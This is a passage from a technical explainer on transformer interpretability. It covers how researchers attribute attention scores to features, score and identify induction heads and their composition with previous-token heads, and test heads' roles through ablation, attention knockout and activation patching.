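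Direct logit attribution nevertheless indicated that the first-layer head had a significant effect on predictions. When the model completed "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", the head appeared to raise "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues then replaced only that head's inputs with inputs from 300 unrelated texts. The head still appeared to raise "bottom" just as much, so it could not have been using the sentence about the cupboard. When they did the same to four other heads with high scores, the scores changed drastically, as one would expect if those heads were using the prompt.

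This is one head in one small model, and the study doesn't show how common such removal is. But anyone who looked only at the cupboard sentence could easily have concluded that the head was helping. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant preference for one word averages out, and using interventions that also capture a head's indirect effects.

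### Why a head attends where it does

An attention pattern shows that a head attends to "Dursley" without showing what made the query and key match. The query and key weights form the head's QK circuit. Before scaling and softmax, the score between positions i and j is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, break this score into interpretable parts. They use sparse autoencoders to write the stream at each position as a sum of features, plus a constant term and an error. If feature a has strength f_a and direction d_a, each pair of features, with a at the current position and b at the position being read, contributes

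f_a f_b (d_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_b).

For example, if the two features have strengths of 2 and 3 and the product in the brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The full score is the sum of these contributions and the terms for the constants and errors. Sorting the contributions by size shows which pairs of features draw the head's attention to a position.

Kamath and colleagues used the method to study how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether the colour of a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour word back to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they did not match. A "yellow" feature at the colour word and a "banana" feature at the noun raised the first group's scores and lowered the second group's. Replacing "yellow" with "red" reversed these effects. The two groups then wrote different information into the stream, which led to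 "Yes" or "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear sign of this.

To test this account, they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the inputs to these heads' queries, while the text still said "yellow". The matching heads then attended less to "banana" and the clashing heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". This intervention is stronger evidence than a list of feature pairs because it changed both the attention and the answer in the predicted direction. The same heads also appeared to distinguish a correct sum from an incorrect one.

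The method explains individual scores, but attention weights depend on how each score compares with the others. A score of 5 gives a position most of the attention if every other position scores 1, and almost none if another position scores 10. One can calculate attributions for the other positions too, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to position, so the score depends partly on information that isn't in the stream. The quality of the features also limits the explanation, because whatever the autoencoder fails to capture ends up in the error term.

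### The choice of texts

All of this evidence depends on which texts a researcher looks at. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that the patterns on a single paragraph of *Harry Potter* could not give much confidence about how a head behaves in general. A researcher studying one task will naturally choose prompts from that task, and a head that seems to specialise in it may do something else most of the time.

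*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes an interactive tool for looking at a head across a broad sample of text. The tool plots all of a model's heads by various metrics, so that unusual ones stand out. For each head, it shows the texts where attention is strongest and the tokens that send or receive the most attention. It also uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to plot queries, keys and outputs in a few dimensions for the pairs of positions where the head writes the longest vectors. For any pair of positions, it can attribute the attention score and the output to features. Luger and colleagues used the tool on several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

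The easiest head to interpret was an induction head that matched rhymes. In one poem, it attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The feature attributions showed a match between an "ee" sound at the end of a line and a line break following such a sound. The approximate matching was all in the QK circuit, and the head then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

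Another head was already known to measure line width, attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text it also attended between the two pieces of a split year, such as "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words. The PCA plots separated these three behaviours clearly. Luger and colleagues treat such plots only as a source of hypotheses, because the directions that vary most need not be the ones that affect attention. When they tried the years from 1000 to 1999 one by one in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The patterns and attributions had not shown this limit, and the individual examples had suggested that the head handled every year in that range.

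Earlier work had described a third head as selecting the right answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question, and its PCA plot was a single cloud. Feature attributions suggested that the head has a broader role and finds content the model has marked as relevant, then copies it when the model is about to mention it. Luger and colleagues lean towards treating this as a single behaviour, but they looked at only a handful of examples and admit that their description is too loose to test properly. They also examined one pair of positions at a time, so they could not have seen a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", which depends on competition between positions.

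The last head attended mainly between places and people, in ways that were hard to interpret from the sampled texts, so the researchers wrote 185 sentences of their own. Each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of them was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This happened because the head's weights made a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, while leaving it nearly unrelated to the keys of other cities.

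The rule was much less clear on ordinary text, and Luger and colleagues think it covers only part of what the head does. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", this attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia into the stream at that word. The later head was responding to that information, which a plot of its own attention could not show.

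## Identifying an induction head and the earlier head it depends on

Induction heads, like the head that attended from "Ivory" to "a", depend on what earlier heads write. Their behaviour is regular enough that researchers can define it, score it automatically and trace their dependence on earlier heads through the weights.

### Scoring attention on repeated random tokens

The name "induction head" at first covered a loose cluster of behaviours and weight patterns that tended to occur together. Olsson and colleagues wanted to find such heads in larger models with MLPs, where the weights are much harder to analyse, so they defined them by behaviour alone. They give the model a random sequence of tokens that repeats. An induction head is any head that does two things on this sequence:

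- Prefix matching: from the current token, it attends back to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the same token.
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The wording of the original definition is misleading. A correction in September 2022 left it describing attention to tokens that "were followed by" the current token. In A B … A, that would be whatever came before the first A. The definition's next sentence makes clear that the intended target is B, the token that induction would predict.

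Random tokens rule out heads that rely on the statistics of ordinary text, such as the one that attends to any surname after "Mrs". Elhage and colleagues think this is probably the hardest test for an induction head. But random strings look nothing like the text a model normally processes, so a high score shows that a head can do induction, but not how much of what it does on ordinary text is induction.

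Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give a formula for the prefix-matching part of the test, which they call the induction score. For a sequence of N tokens followed by one exact repetition, it is

I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), with i running from N + 1 to 2N − 1,

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, written A_ij in earlier sections. Suppose the sequence is A B C D E A B C D E, so that N is 5, and a head has the following weights:

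| Current position | Token | Target position | Token there | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | 2 | B | 0.90 |
| 7 | B | 3 | C | 0.80 |
| 8 | C | 4 | D | 0.85 |
| 9 | D | 5 | E | 0.65 |

The weights add up to 3.20, and dividing by 4 gives a score of 0.80. The formula leaves out the final E because the token that followed the first E is the A that starts the second copy.

A head that attended equally to every token it can read would score about 0.14 on this sequence, and about 0.0007 with the 1,000 tokens that Bajaj and colleagues use. But a head that always attended four positions back, regardless of the tokens, would also get a perfect score here, because the target is always N − 1 positions back. Repeating the test with sequences of different lengths distinguishes such a head from an induction head.

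The length also affects genuine induction heads. Suppose that, before the softmax, a head gives the target a score of 6 and every other position a score of 0. At the first token of the second copy, the target receives a weight of 0.99 if the sequence has five tokens, but only 0.29 if it has a thousand, because each of the other positions takes a small share. The head is the same in both cases, so a cut-off that works for short sequences may be far too strict for long ones.

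Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, and repeat the sequence four times after a start-of-text marker. They average the score over ten such sequences. They say that the measurements form a continuum, with a clear subset of heads far above chance, and that the distribution is sharper in their small models than in their large ones. They don't draw a sharp line between induction heads and the rest.

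Bajaj and colleagues avoid a cut-off by ranking the heads. In the base versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they report average scores of 0.54 for Mistral, 0.45 for Gemma 2, 0.34 for Llama 3.1 and 0.26 for Qwen2.5. These averages are surprisingly high. If they are right, the average head in Mistral puts about half its attention on the one correct token among more than a thousand, which is hard to reconcile with evidence that many heads in large models attend mostly to the first token. The study uses the scores mainly to decide which heads to remove first, which requires only that the order be right. But the ranking can't show how many heads do induction, because it would have a top 100 even if fewer than 100 did.

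High-scoring heads also turn up at different depths. In Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, these heads form in the last layer. In models with 24 or 40 layers, most form in the first half of the layers. Tom Lieberum, who applied the same behavioural definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, found candidates mostly from the middle layers onwards. The induction heads in a new model may therefore be at a different depth than in a familiar one.

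### Scoring what the head copies

The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, so Olsson and colleagues score copying separately. They generate another sequence of 25 random tokens and convert the head's output into logits. They subtract the average logit and set negative values to zero, which leaves only the tokens that the head promotes. They then compare how much the head promotes the token it attends to with how much it promotes all the tokens in the sequence. This ratio ranges from 0, when the head promotes only other tokens, to 0.5, when it promotes only the attended token, and they rescale it to range from −1 to 1.

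Zero is therefore the midpoint of this scale, not the chance level. If a head promoted all 25 tokens equally, the attended token would account for about a twenty-fifth of the total, and the head would score roughly −0.85. So a mildly negative score doesn't necessarily mean that the head suppresses what it attends to.

In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend like induction heads but have negative copying scores. They call these "anti-copying" heads and leave them unexplained. Such a head doesn't meet the definition of an induction head, however cleanly it attends. One would have to look at the logits to find out whether it lowers the attended token's logit or only raises other logits more.

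Olsson and colleagues also report that they meant to begin the copying sequences with the same start-of-text marker but accidentally left it out. Without it, some heads that match prefixes on real text could get abnormally low scores on the test sequences. The marker is probably an attention sink, so leaving it out may disturb the behaviour being tested.

In small attention-only models, one can check both behavioural scores against the weights. The copying score correlates well with the eigenvalue test of the OV circuit, and the prefix-matching score correlates well with a similar test of the weights that decide where the head attends. In large models, the weights are not readable in this way, so the scores lack this check.

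### Heads that pass the test and do more than copy

Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads with more complicated behaviour in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and described three:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal-copying head, in layer 21, does what the basic account predicts. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, it helps the model repeat "Dursley" and "a small son", and it repeats whole sentences when the researchers paste them in a second time. It is the plainest induction head in the table, but it has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three. A cut-off of 0.8 would exclude it and keep the other two.

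The translation head, in layer 7, also copies repeated random strings. When the prompt contains the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attends from each word of a translation to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next. A plot of this attention shows an irregular diagonal, because word order and the number of tokens differ between the languages.

This head shows why one needs both scores. It places 85 percent of its attention on the induction target, but its copying score is only 0.20. That is still well above the score of a head with no preference for the attended token, so it does copy on random strings, though much less cleanly than the other two heads. On the translations, it doesn't always directly raise the logit of the right word, even when it attends to the matching word. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output. The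 copying score measures only the head's direct effect on the logits, so it would not include any effect through those layers.

The researchers tested the pattern-matching head on lines that pair a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that combination of categories. "April frog" is 0, "June grape" is 1, "purple frog" is 2 and "blue pear" is 3. From the colon before each number, the head placed about 65 percent of its attention on the correct positions, in earlier lines with the same combination. A head that attended to earlier lines at random would have placed about a quarter of its attention on such lines. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" rather than to a line about a grey bird, even though that line shared the word "bird". The paper places this head in layer 8 in one passage and in layer 26 in another, so it can't be used reliably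 to compare the depths of heads.

These examples are anecdotes from one model, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, but they show that a head that passes the random-token test can do more than repeat text literally. The researchers suggest two explanations. The head may follow a general rule, "find something similar and continue it in the same way", which amounts to copying when the text repeats exactly. Or it may copy literally when it works from the token embeddings and match by meaning when it works from the output of earlier layers, where an English word and its French translation may have similar vectors.

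Other heads raise the logit of a different token from the one they attend to. For instance, a head might attend to "pen" and raise the logit of "writing", because a pen is used for writing. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for such heads in InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 384 heads. They used scientific abstracts with annotated relations between terms. They considered a head only when its attention weight on the first term of a pair was at least about twice its weight on any other token, and measured how much it promoted the second term compared with everything earlier in the text.

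The highest values for subject-verb and verb-object links were close to 0.3. When Ren and colleagues replaced the related token with an arbitrary one, the values stayed below 0.1. They also found between 5 and 15 heads for each of seven semantic relations, such as "part of" and "used for". These heads attend strongly to one token and promote another, so an attention plot alone would give the wrong idea of what they write. The name "semantic induction head" is a little misleading because the measure doesn't require the current token to have occurred before, so a head can qualify without doing any prefix matching.

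### How two heads produce the match

The scores describe what an induction head does. The earlier example, A B C D E A, can show how the head does this when the model is about to predict the token after the second A.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from B to A. It writes into the stream at B a record that amounts to "A came before me", and it leaves similar records at the other positions.
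2. The induction head computes its key at B from the stream there, which now contains that record.
3. At the second A, it computes a query from the current token.
4. The query matches the key at B, so the head attends to B. Its OV circuit then copies B and raises B's logit.

The head finds the position of B by matching the token that came before it, and then copies B. The match hardly depends on which token B is, so the rule works for any pair of tokens.

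We can find the match in the attention score. Let e_j be the embedding of the token at position j, and let W_OV^p be the product of the previous-token head's output and value weights. If that head attends entirely to the preceding position, the stream at j contains e_j + W_OV^p e_(j−1). Leaving out normalisation, scaling and all the other heads, the induction head's score is

s_ij = e_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K e_j + e_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_OV^p e_(j−1).

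The term with e_j compares the current token with the token at j. The term with e_(j−1) compares it with the token before j, and this term produces induction. It has to be large when the two tokens are the same and small when they differ. In the earlier example with scores of 6 and 0, this term would supply the 6 at B.

Without an earlier layer, that term doesn't exist. A standard first-layer head would therefore give B the same score in A B C D E A as in D B C A E A, even though B follows an A only in the first sequence. Adding more heads to the layer doesn't help, because they run in parallel and none can use another's output.

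One small exception comes from the way tokenisers split words. " Ralph" may be a single token after a space, but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". This looks like induction, but it doesn't depend on another head because the single token " Ralph" already contains the whole name.

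What matters is that the key contains information about the preceding token, and a different architecture can supply this directly. Olsson and colleagues built models with "smeared" keys, in which each head mixes the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

k_j′ = σ k_j + (1 − σ) k_(j−1).

Here σ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, a one-layer model went through the same abrupt transition in training as deeper models, while an ordinary one-layer model did not. So the usual claim that induction needs two layers is about standard transformers.

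### Measuring whether one head uses another

When a later head uses what an earlier head wrote, researchers call it composition. In key composition, the later head uses that information to compute its keys, as in the example above, and in query composition it uses it to compute its queries. Both change where the later head attends. In value composition, the earlier head's output becomes part of what the later head moves. Two heads that each copy from the preceding position could in this way carry information two positions forward, acting together much like a single extra head.

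To search for composition in the weights, Elhage and colleagues measure how strongly the later head reads from the directions that the earlier head writes to. For key composition, the score is

‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖),

where the superscripts 1 and 2 label the earlier and later heads, W_QK stands for W_Qᵀ W_K, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score for queries uses the transpose of W_QK², and the score for values uses W_OV² instead. None of these scores depends on the arbitrary choice of coordinates inside either head.

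For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and the earlier head reads and writes only along the first axis. The score is 1 if the later head's keys also read only the first axis, and 0 if they read only the second. If W_QK² is the identity matrix, the keys read both axes equally and the score is about 0.71.

Even random matrices overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score for random matrices of the same shape. Most pairs of heads in their two-layer model scored below this baseline. The clear exceptions all paired the same first-layer head, which attended mainly to the preceding token, with one of several second-layer heads, which turned out to be the induction heads.

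A high score only shows that one head reads where another writes. The later head could use the information to avoid a matching token instead of attending to it, and the score would be the same. Elhage and colleagues therefore looked at the eigenvalues of the matrix that compares the current token with the preceding one. For every induction head, these were overwhelmingly positive, which suggests a preference for identical tokens. The heads' OV circuits had mostly positive eigenvalues too. Although the researchers had picked these heads for their high composition, they argue that the result isn't circular because strong composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues.

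#### The correction to the composition diagram

After publication, the team discovered that a diagram of these scores was wrong because of a bug in a software library. For some quantities, such as the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues, one can swap the order of two matrices before multiplying them and get the same answer more cheaply. The library did the same for the norm, where the swap isn't valid. Take

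P = [0 1; 0 0] and Q = [0 0; 0 1],

where a semicolon separates the rows. PQ has a norm of 1, while QP is zero.

For keys, the faulty calculation measured roughly whether the later head builds its query from the same kind of information that the earlier head moves, rather than composition in general. An induction head needs this for a match, so the original diagram made the induction pairs stand out and hid most of the others.

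The corrected diagram still shows key composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows more composition elsewhere. Most importantly, two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The original claim that the only significant composition was with a single first-layer head no longer holds.

The extra connection makes sense because a match on one token is often ambiguous. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the dog", matching only "the" gives no basis for choosing between "cat" and "dog". Matching several preceding tokens can resolve the ambiguity. Elhage and colleagues had already seen other two-layer models in which an earlier head attends more than one token back, presumably for this purpose.

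An independent replication also suggests that the simplest circuit doesn't fully explain what an induction head does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described it in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. The Redwood team replaced a head's attention scores in two-layer attention-only models with idealised ones, then measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one token back avoided 99 percent of the increase. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token, avoided about 65 percent, and adding matches on two tokens raised this to about 75 percent. Roughly a quarter of the induction head's effect on loss therefore depended on attention that these rules don't describe.

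### The same behaviour from positions

Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 also has induction heads that work in another way. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token embedding at the start, so its heads can move information about positions through the residual stream.

In A B C D E A, the earlier head then acts at the second A instead of at B. It attends from the second A to the first and copies information about the first A's position, so the stream at the second A contains something like "there was an A at position 1". The induction head uses this in its query. Its weights turn the vector for position 1 into one that matches position 2, so the head attends to B.

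The shift from 1 to 2 is possible because such position vectors often follow sine and cosine waves. Moving forward by one position then rotates the vector by a fixed amount, and a head's weights can carry out that rotation.

| | Matching by preceding token | Matching by position |
|---|---|---|
| Where the earlier head attends from | B | Second A |
| Where it attends to | First A | First A |
| What it writes | Which token came before | Where the same token occurred |
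| What the induction head uses it for | Keys | Queries |

Both versions attend to B and raise its logit, so both can have the same prefix-matching and copying scores. However, removing the information about the preceding token stored at B would disable the version that matches by preceding token but not the position-based one. Composition scores could also help tell them apart, since one version uses the earlier head's output in its keys and the other uses it in its queries.

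The position-based version needs the residual stream to carry positional information. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained don't add that information to the stream, and neither does rotary position embedding. Their brief report on GPT-2 doesn't say how many of the model's induction heads work this way.

### How the smallest circuit forms

In a small enough model, one can write down all the weights and follow the circuit as it forms. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs. Each input listed item-label pairs and repeated one item at the end, and the model had to give that item's label. The label is the token that followed the item earlier, so an induction head can solve the task.

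In the first layer of the trained model, each position attended to the one before it. In the second, the final item attended to the label whose stored item matched it, and the output layer produced that label. The model had position vectors in its residual stream, but it learned to match by the preceding token rather than by passing a position to the query.

Muşat and colleagues then simplified the model further so that they could analyse its training mathematically. Instead of adding each layer's output to the stream, the simplified model places it alongside what is already there, which keeps the different kinds of information separate. The researchers proved that if all the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In experiments, only 3 of these 19 numbers grew large:

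- α controls how strongly each label attends to its own item in the first layer.
- β controls how strongly the final item attends to a label whose stored item matches it.
- γ controls how strongly the output layer passes on the label that the second layer found.

Together these make up an induction head. When the researchers trained only these three and held the other 16 at zero, the circuit formed in nearly the same way and slightly faster, so it didn't depend on the rest to form.

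The second layer learns to use the first layer's output before the first layer is ready, with γ growing first, then β, then α. At the start, both attention layers simply average over what they can read. That average contains the right label along with the wrong ones, so passing it on helps the model a little, and γ grows. The second layer can then learn to match, because even an untrained first layer leaves a faint trace of each item at its label. The trace is strongest there because the label comes directly after the item and averages over fewer tokens than later positions do. Once the second layer uses this trace, strengthening it reduces the loss quickly, and α grows.

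The time until γ emerges grows in proportion to N, the number of pairs in the input, and the times for β and α grow in proportion to N². For large N, doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the whole circuit take about four times as long to form. The proof of the order and timing assumes that only these three numbers can change, that the input vectors are all at right angles to one another, and that the question always concerns the last pair. Experiments with the simplified model matched the predicted timing.

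The order may well be different in a language model trained on ordinary text, which meets none of these conditions and whose heads have many other things to learn. But in this model, the two layers became useful together, and the later one began to depend on the earlier one while the earlier one still did very little. This makes it harder to think of the induction head as something added to a finished previous-token head.

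### What the induction head's output leaves out

Elhage and colleagues describe the induction heads in their two-layer model as "totally reliant" on the previous-token head to determine where to attend. The induction head's own output hardly reflects this. If nearly all the attention at the second A goes to B, then

o ≈ W_O W_V x_B,

where x_B is the stream at B. The previous-token head's main contribution was to make the attention weight on B large, and by this point the weight is just a number close to 1. A position-based circuit, or a head that always attends four positions back, could have produced the same weight and almost the same output. The stream at B does contain the record that A came before, and some of it may end up in o. But finding it there wouldn't show that the head had used it to choose B.

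The previous-token head may also have almost no direct effect on B's logit, and gradients can miss the connection between the two heads. The gradient measures how much a small change in an attention score would alter the attention weight. For a weight A, it is A(1 − A), which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when the weight is 0.99. Elhage and colleagues point out that a gradient-based method could therefore attribute very little to the token before B when the induction head attends most strongly to B, even though the head attends to B because of that token.

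## Removing or replacing one head's output

A previous-token head may have almost no direct effect on any logit, yet the induction head can't find "Dursley" without it. To test for this kind of dependence, a researcher runs the model on a text, replaces the head's output o with another vector, and measures how the prediction changes. This is called ablation if the new vector carries no information about the text, and patching if it comes from a second prompt chosen for comparison. Two careful experiments on the same head can give very different results, because the result depends on the replacement vector, which later components receive the change, and how the researcher measures the effect.

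### What takes the head's place

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros, as if the head didn't exist. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of reference texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text, picked at random.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of a certain token on every input, and another 0.5 on the one input in a hundred where the token is relevant. Its average contribution is then 2.005.

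| Replacement | Cost to the logit when the token is relevant | Cost on other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| The head's average | 0.495 | −0.005 |
| Output from a random other input | Usually 0.5 | Usually 0 |

Zero ablation on the relevant inputs has a large effect, but four fifths of it comes from a constant that the head adds regardless of the text. Someone who ran only this test might take the whole effect as evidence that the head specialises in those inputs.

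Both numbers are correct. The model loses 2.5 if the head is removed, so this is the right figure for someone who wants to prune it. The 0.5 is what the head contributes because of this input, which is usually what people mean when they say that a head performs some function. The constant acts like a bias, and training could have put it elsewhere in the model without changing any prediction.

Zero ablation also puts later layers in a state that never occurred in training, because they have always received the extra 2.0. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head could "break" neurons in an MLP by shifting their effective bias, even if the head has no meaningful role there.

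Mean ablation avoids this problem, but its result depends on the reference texts. If the token is relevant in half of them, the average is 2.25 and the ablation causes a drop of only 0.25. If the reference texts are all prompts from the task, the token is relevant in every one, the average is 2.5, and the ablation causes no drop, so the head seems to have no role in a task it helps with.

Replacing a head's output with its average can give later layers a vector that the head never writes. Suppose a head writes +3 in some direction after singular nouns and −3 after plural ones. If the two are equally common, the average is 0, and a later MLP may respond to 0 in a way that it never does on real text. Resampling instead uses the head's output on another randomly chosen input, so the replacement is always one the head could have produced. But in this example, half the replacements will indicate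 the wrong kind of noun rather than leave that information out. A single random replacement is therefore weak evidence, and researchers have to average the results over many.

### Holding later attention fixed

Removing a head can change what later heads move and also where they attend. Olsson and colleagues separate these effects by running the model twice on the same text:

1. They run the intact model and record every head's attention pattern.
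2. They run it again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force all the heads to use the recorded patterns.

In the second run, later heads compute their values from the altered stream but keep their attention patterns from the first run. This is useful because a head with a fixed pattern acts linearly on its input. Leaving normalisation aside, the ablation therefore subtracts from the logits every term that passes through the head, though the subtraction is exact only if the model has no MLPs.

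The method misses any head that works by changing where later heads attend, as the previous-token head does. If the induction head has to use its recorded attention pattern, it attends to "Dursley" regardless of what the previous-token head wrote, so removing the previous-token head seems to do almost no harm.

Comparing this result with an ordinary ablation shows how much of a head's effect comes from changing later heads' attention patterns. If removing a head lowers the logit of "Dursley" by 3.0 normally but by only 0.1 with patterns fixed, nearly all of its effect comes from those changes. The main charts in Olsson and colleagues' paper show only the fixed-pattern version, so a small effect for an early head in those charts doesn't mean that the induction heads could work without it.

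### Blocking one attention link

A narrower intervention, called attention knockout, leaves the head in place but stops it from attending from one position to another. The researcher sets the attention score for that pair of positions to minus infinity, so softmax gives the pair a weight of zero. This tests whether the head's usefulness depends on attention between those two positions.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) compares knockout with mean ablation in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Crosbie and Shutova scored every head for prefix matching on repeated random tokens and selected the top 1 percent, about 10 heads in Llama and 23 in InternLM. For the mean ablation, they averaged each head's activations over 500 long samples of ordinary English.

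Their main tasks used meaningless labels. Each prompt listed short sequences labelled "Foo" or "Bar" and ended with one that the model had to label. In the repetition task, "Foo" marked sequences like P L P L, and "Bar" marked random letters. The recursion task used sequences like U Q Q Q, and the centre-embedding task used ones like C B V B C. Other tasks paired words from different categories, such as a fruit with an animal or furniture with a profession, and the harder versions had four labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with ten examples per prompt for the letter tasks and twenty for one of the four-label word tasks.

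| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Link blocked in those heads | Random 1% from the same layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama, recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama, centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 74.6 |
| Llama, word pairs | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 76.5 |
| InternLM, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
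| InternLM, recursion | 88.5 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 87.1 |
| InternLM, centre-embedding | 75.3 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 74.3 |
| InternLM, word pairs | 77.3 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 76.8 |

In Llama, blocking the link did 80 to 97 percent as much damage as removing the heads. In InternLM, it did slightly more damage than removal, and the gap grew when Crosbie and Shutova extended both interventions to the top 3 percent of heads. On the repetition task, accuracy then fell to 72.5 with the heads removed and to 61.2 with the link blocked.

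Disabling part of a head can do more harm than removing all of it, which Crosbie and Shutova take as a sign that these heads depend on their usual attention pattern. A more specific explanation may be that softmax shifts the blocked token's weight onto the remaining tokens. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the right token, 0.15 to an attention sink and 0.05 to an irrelevant word. If the right token is blocked, the weights become 0.75 on the sink and 0.25 on the irrelevant word, because they still have to sum to 1. The head still produces an output, but with five times as much attention on the irrelevant word. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with a fixed vector, which may do less harm. Crosbie and Shutova didn't test this explanation.

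The block was also quite broad. In the letter tasks, it stopped the heads from attending from a colon to any token that had followed an earlier colon. Those tokens are labels in these prompts, so the final colon lost access to every earlier label, right or wrong. In the word tasks, the block also covered words that had followed a word of the same category. It would impair any head that helps by reading labels, however the head chooses among them. The result is therefore good evidence that the selected heads help mainly by attending to the blocked tokens, but much weaker evidence that they pick out the right one by matching what came before it.

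The word tasks with two labels are a better test of matching. For these tasks, Crosbie and Shutova chose examples so that a prompt ending in "mango shark" would never include, say, "mango monkey". The heads therefore couldn't copy the label from an earlier line about a mango and would have had to match by category. With five examples, Llama's accuracy on fruit and furniture pairs fell from 83.1 to 72.1 when Crosbie and Shutova removed the top 1 percent of heads, and to 71.8 when they blocked the link.

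They also repeated the removals with zeros in place of averages. When they removed the top 1 percent of heads in Llama, the choice made little difference on the repetition task, where accuracy was 59.5 with zeros and 59.7 with averages. When they removed the top 3 percent, it made a large difference on the fruit and furniture pairs with ten examples, where accuracy was 79.2 with zeros and 69.4 with averages. So mean ablation isn't always less damaging than using zeros, although it was in the example with the constant 2.0. An average taken from ordinary English may be misleading in a prompt made of labelled word pairs.

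### Patching from a contrasting prompt

Ablation shows what happens when a head's information is missing. Patching shows what happens when the head carries the information from a different prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the output of every head.
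2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record its predictions.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with the one saved from the clean prompt.

If the model now leans towards "Paris", the head's output was carrying something that distinguishes the two prompts.

Researchers can also put a head's corrupted output into the clean run, and the two methods can give different results. If the answer needs two heads together, restoring only one head's clean output in the corrupted run may have no effect, while corrupting either head in the clean run spoils the answer. If either head is enough, restoring one may bring back the answer, while corrupting only one does no harm.

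Patching detects only the differences between the two prompts, so what it can find depends on the contrasting prompt. Suppose the clean text has "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", and the contrasting text has "Mrs Potter" in place of "Mrs Dursley". The induction head copies a different surname in each, so patching its output has a clear effect. But the previous-token head writes the same record at either surname, that "Mrs" came before. Patching that record changes nothing, and one might wrongly conclude that the head has no role. If the contrasting text has "Mr Dursley" instead, the record is different, and restoring the clean one should let the induction head find "Dursley" again.

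Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens instead of replacing them with other tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". In the swapped version, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". They patched every head in turn, averaged the results over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean.

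Zhang and Nanda detected different sets of heads when they added noise to token embeddings than when they swapped tokens. With noise, two of their three measures suggested that one first-layer head pushed the model away from the right answer, although earlier research by Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. On clean sentences, this head attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name is a repeat. With noise in the embedding of the second "John", most of that attention disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suspect, on evidence they call tentative, that noise puts the model into states that never occur on real text. They recommend swapping tokens instead.

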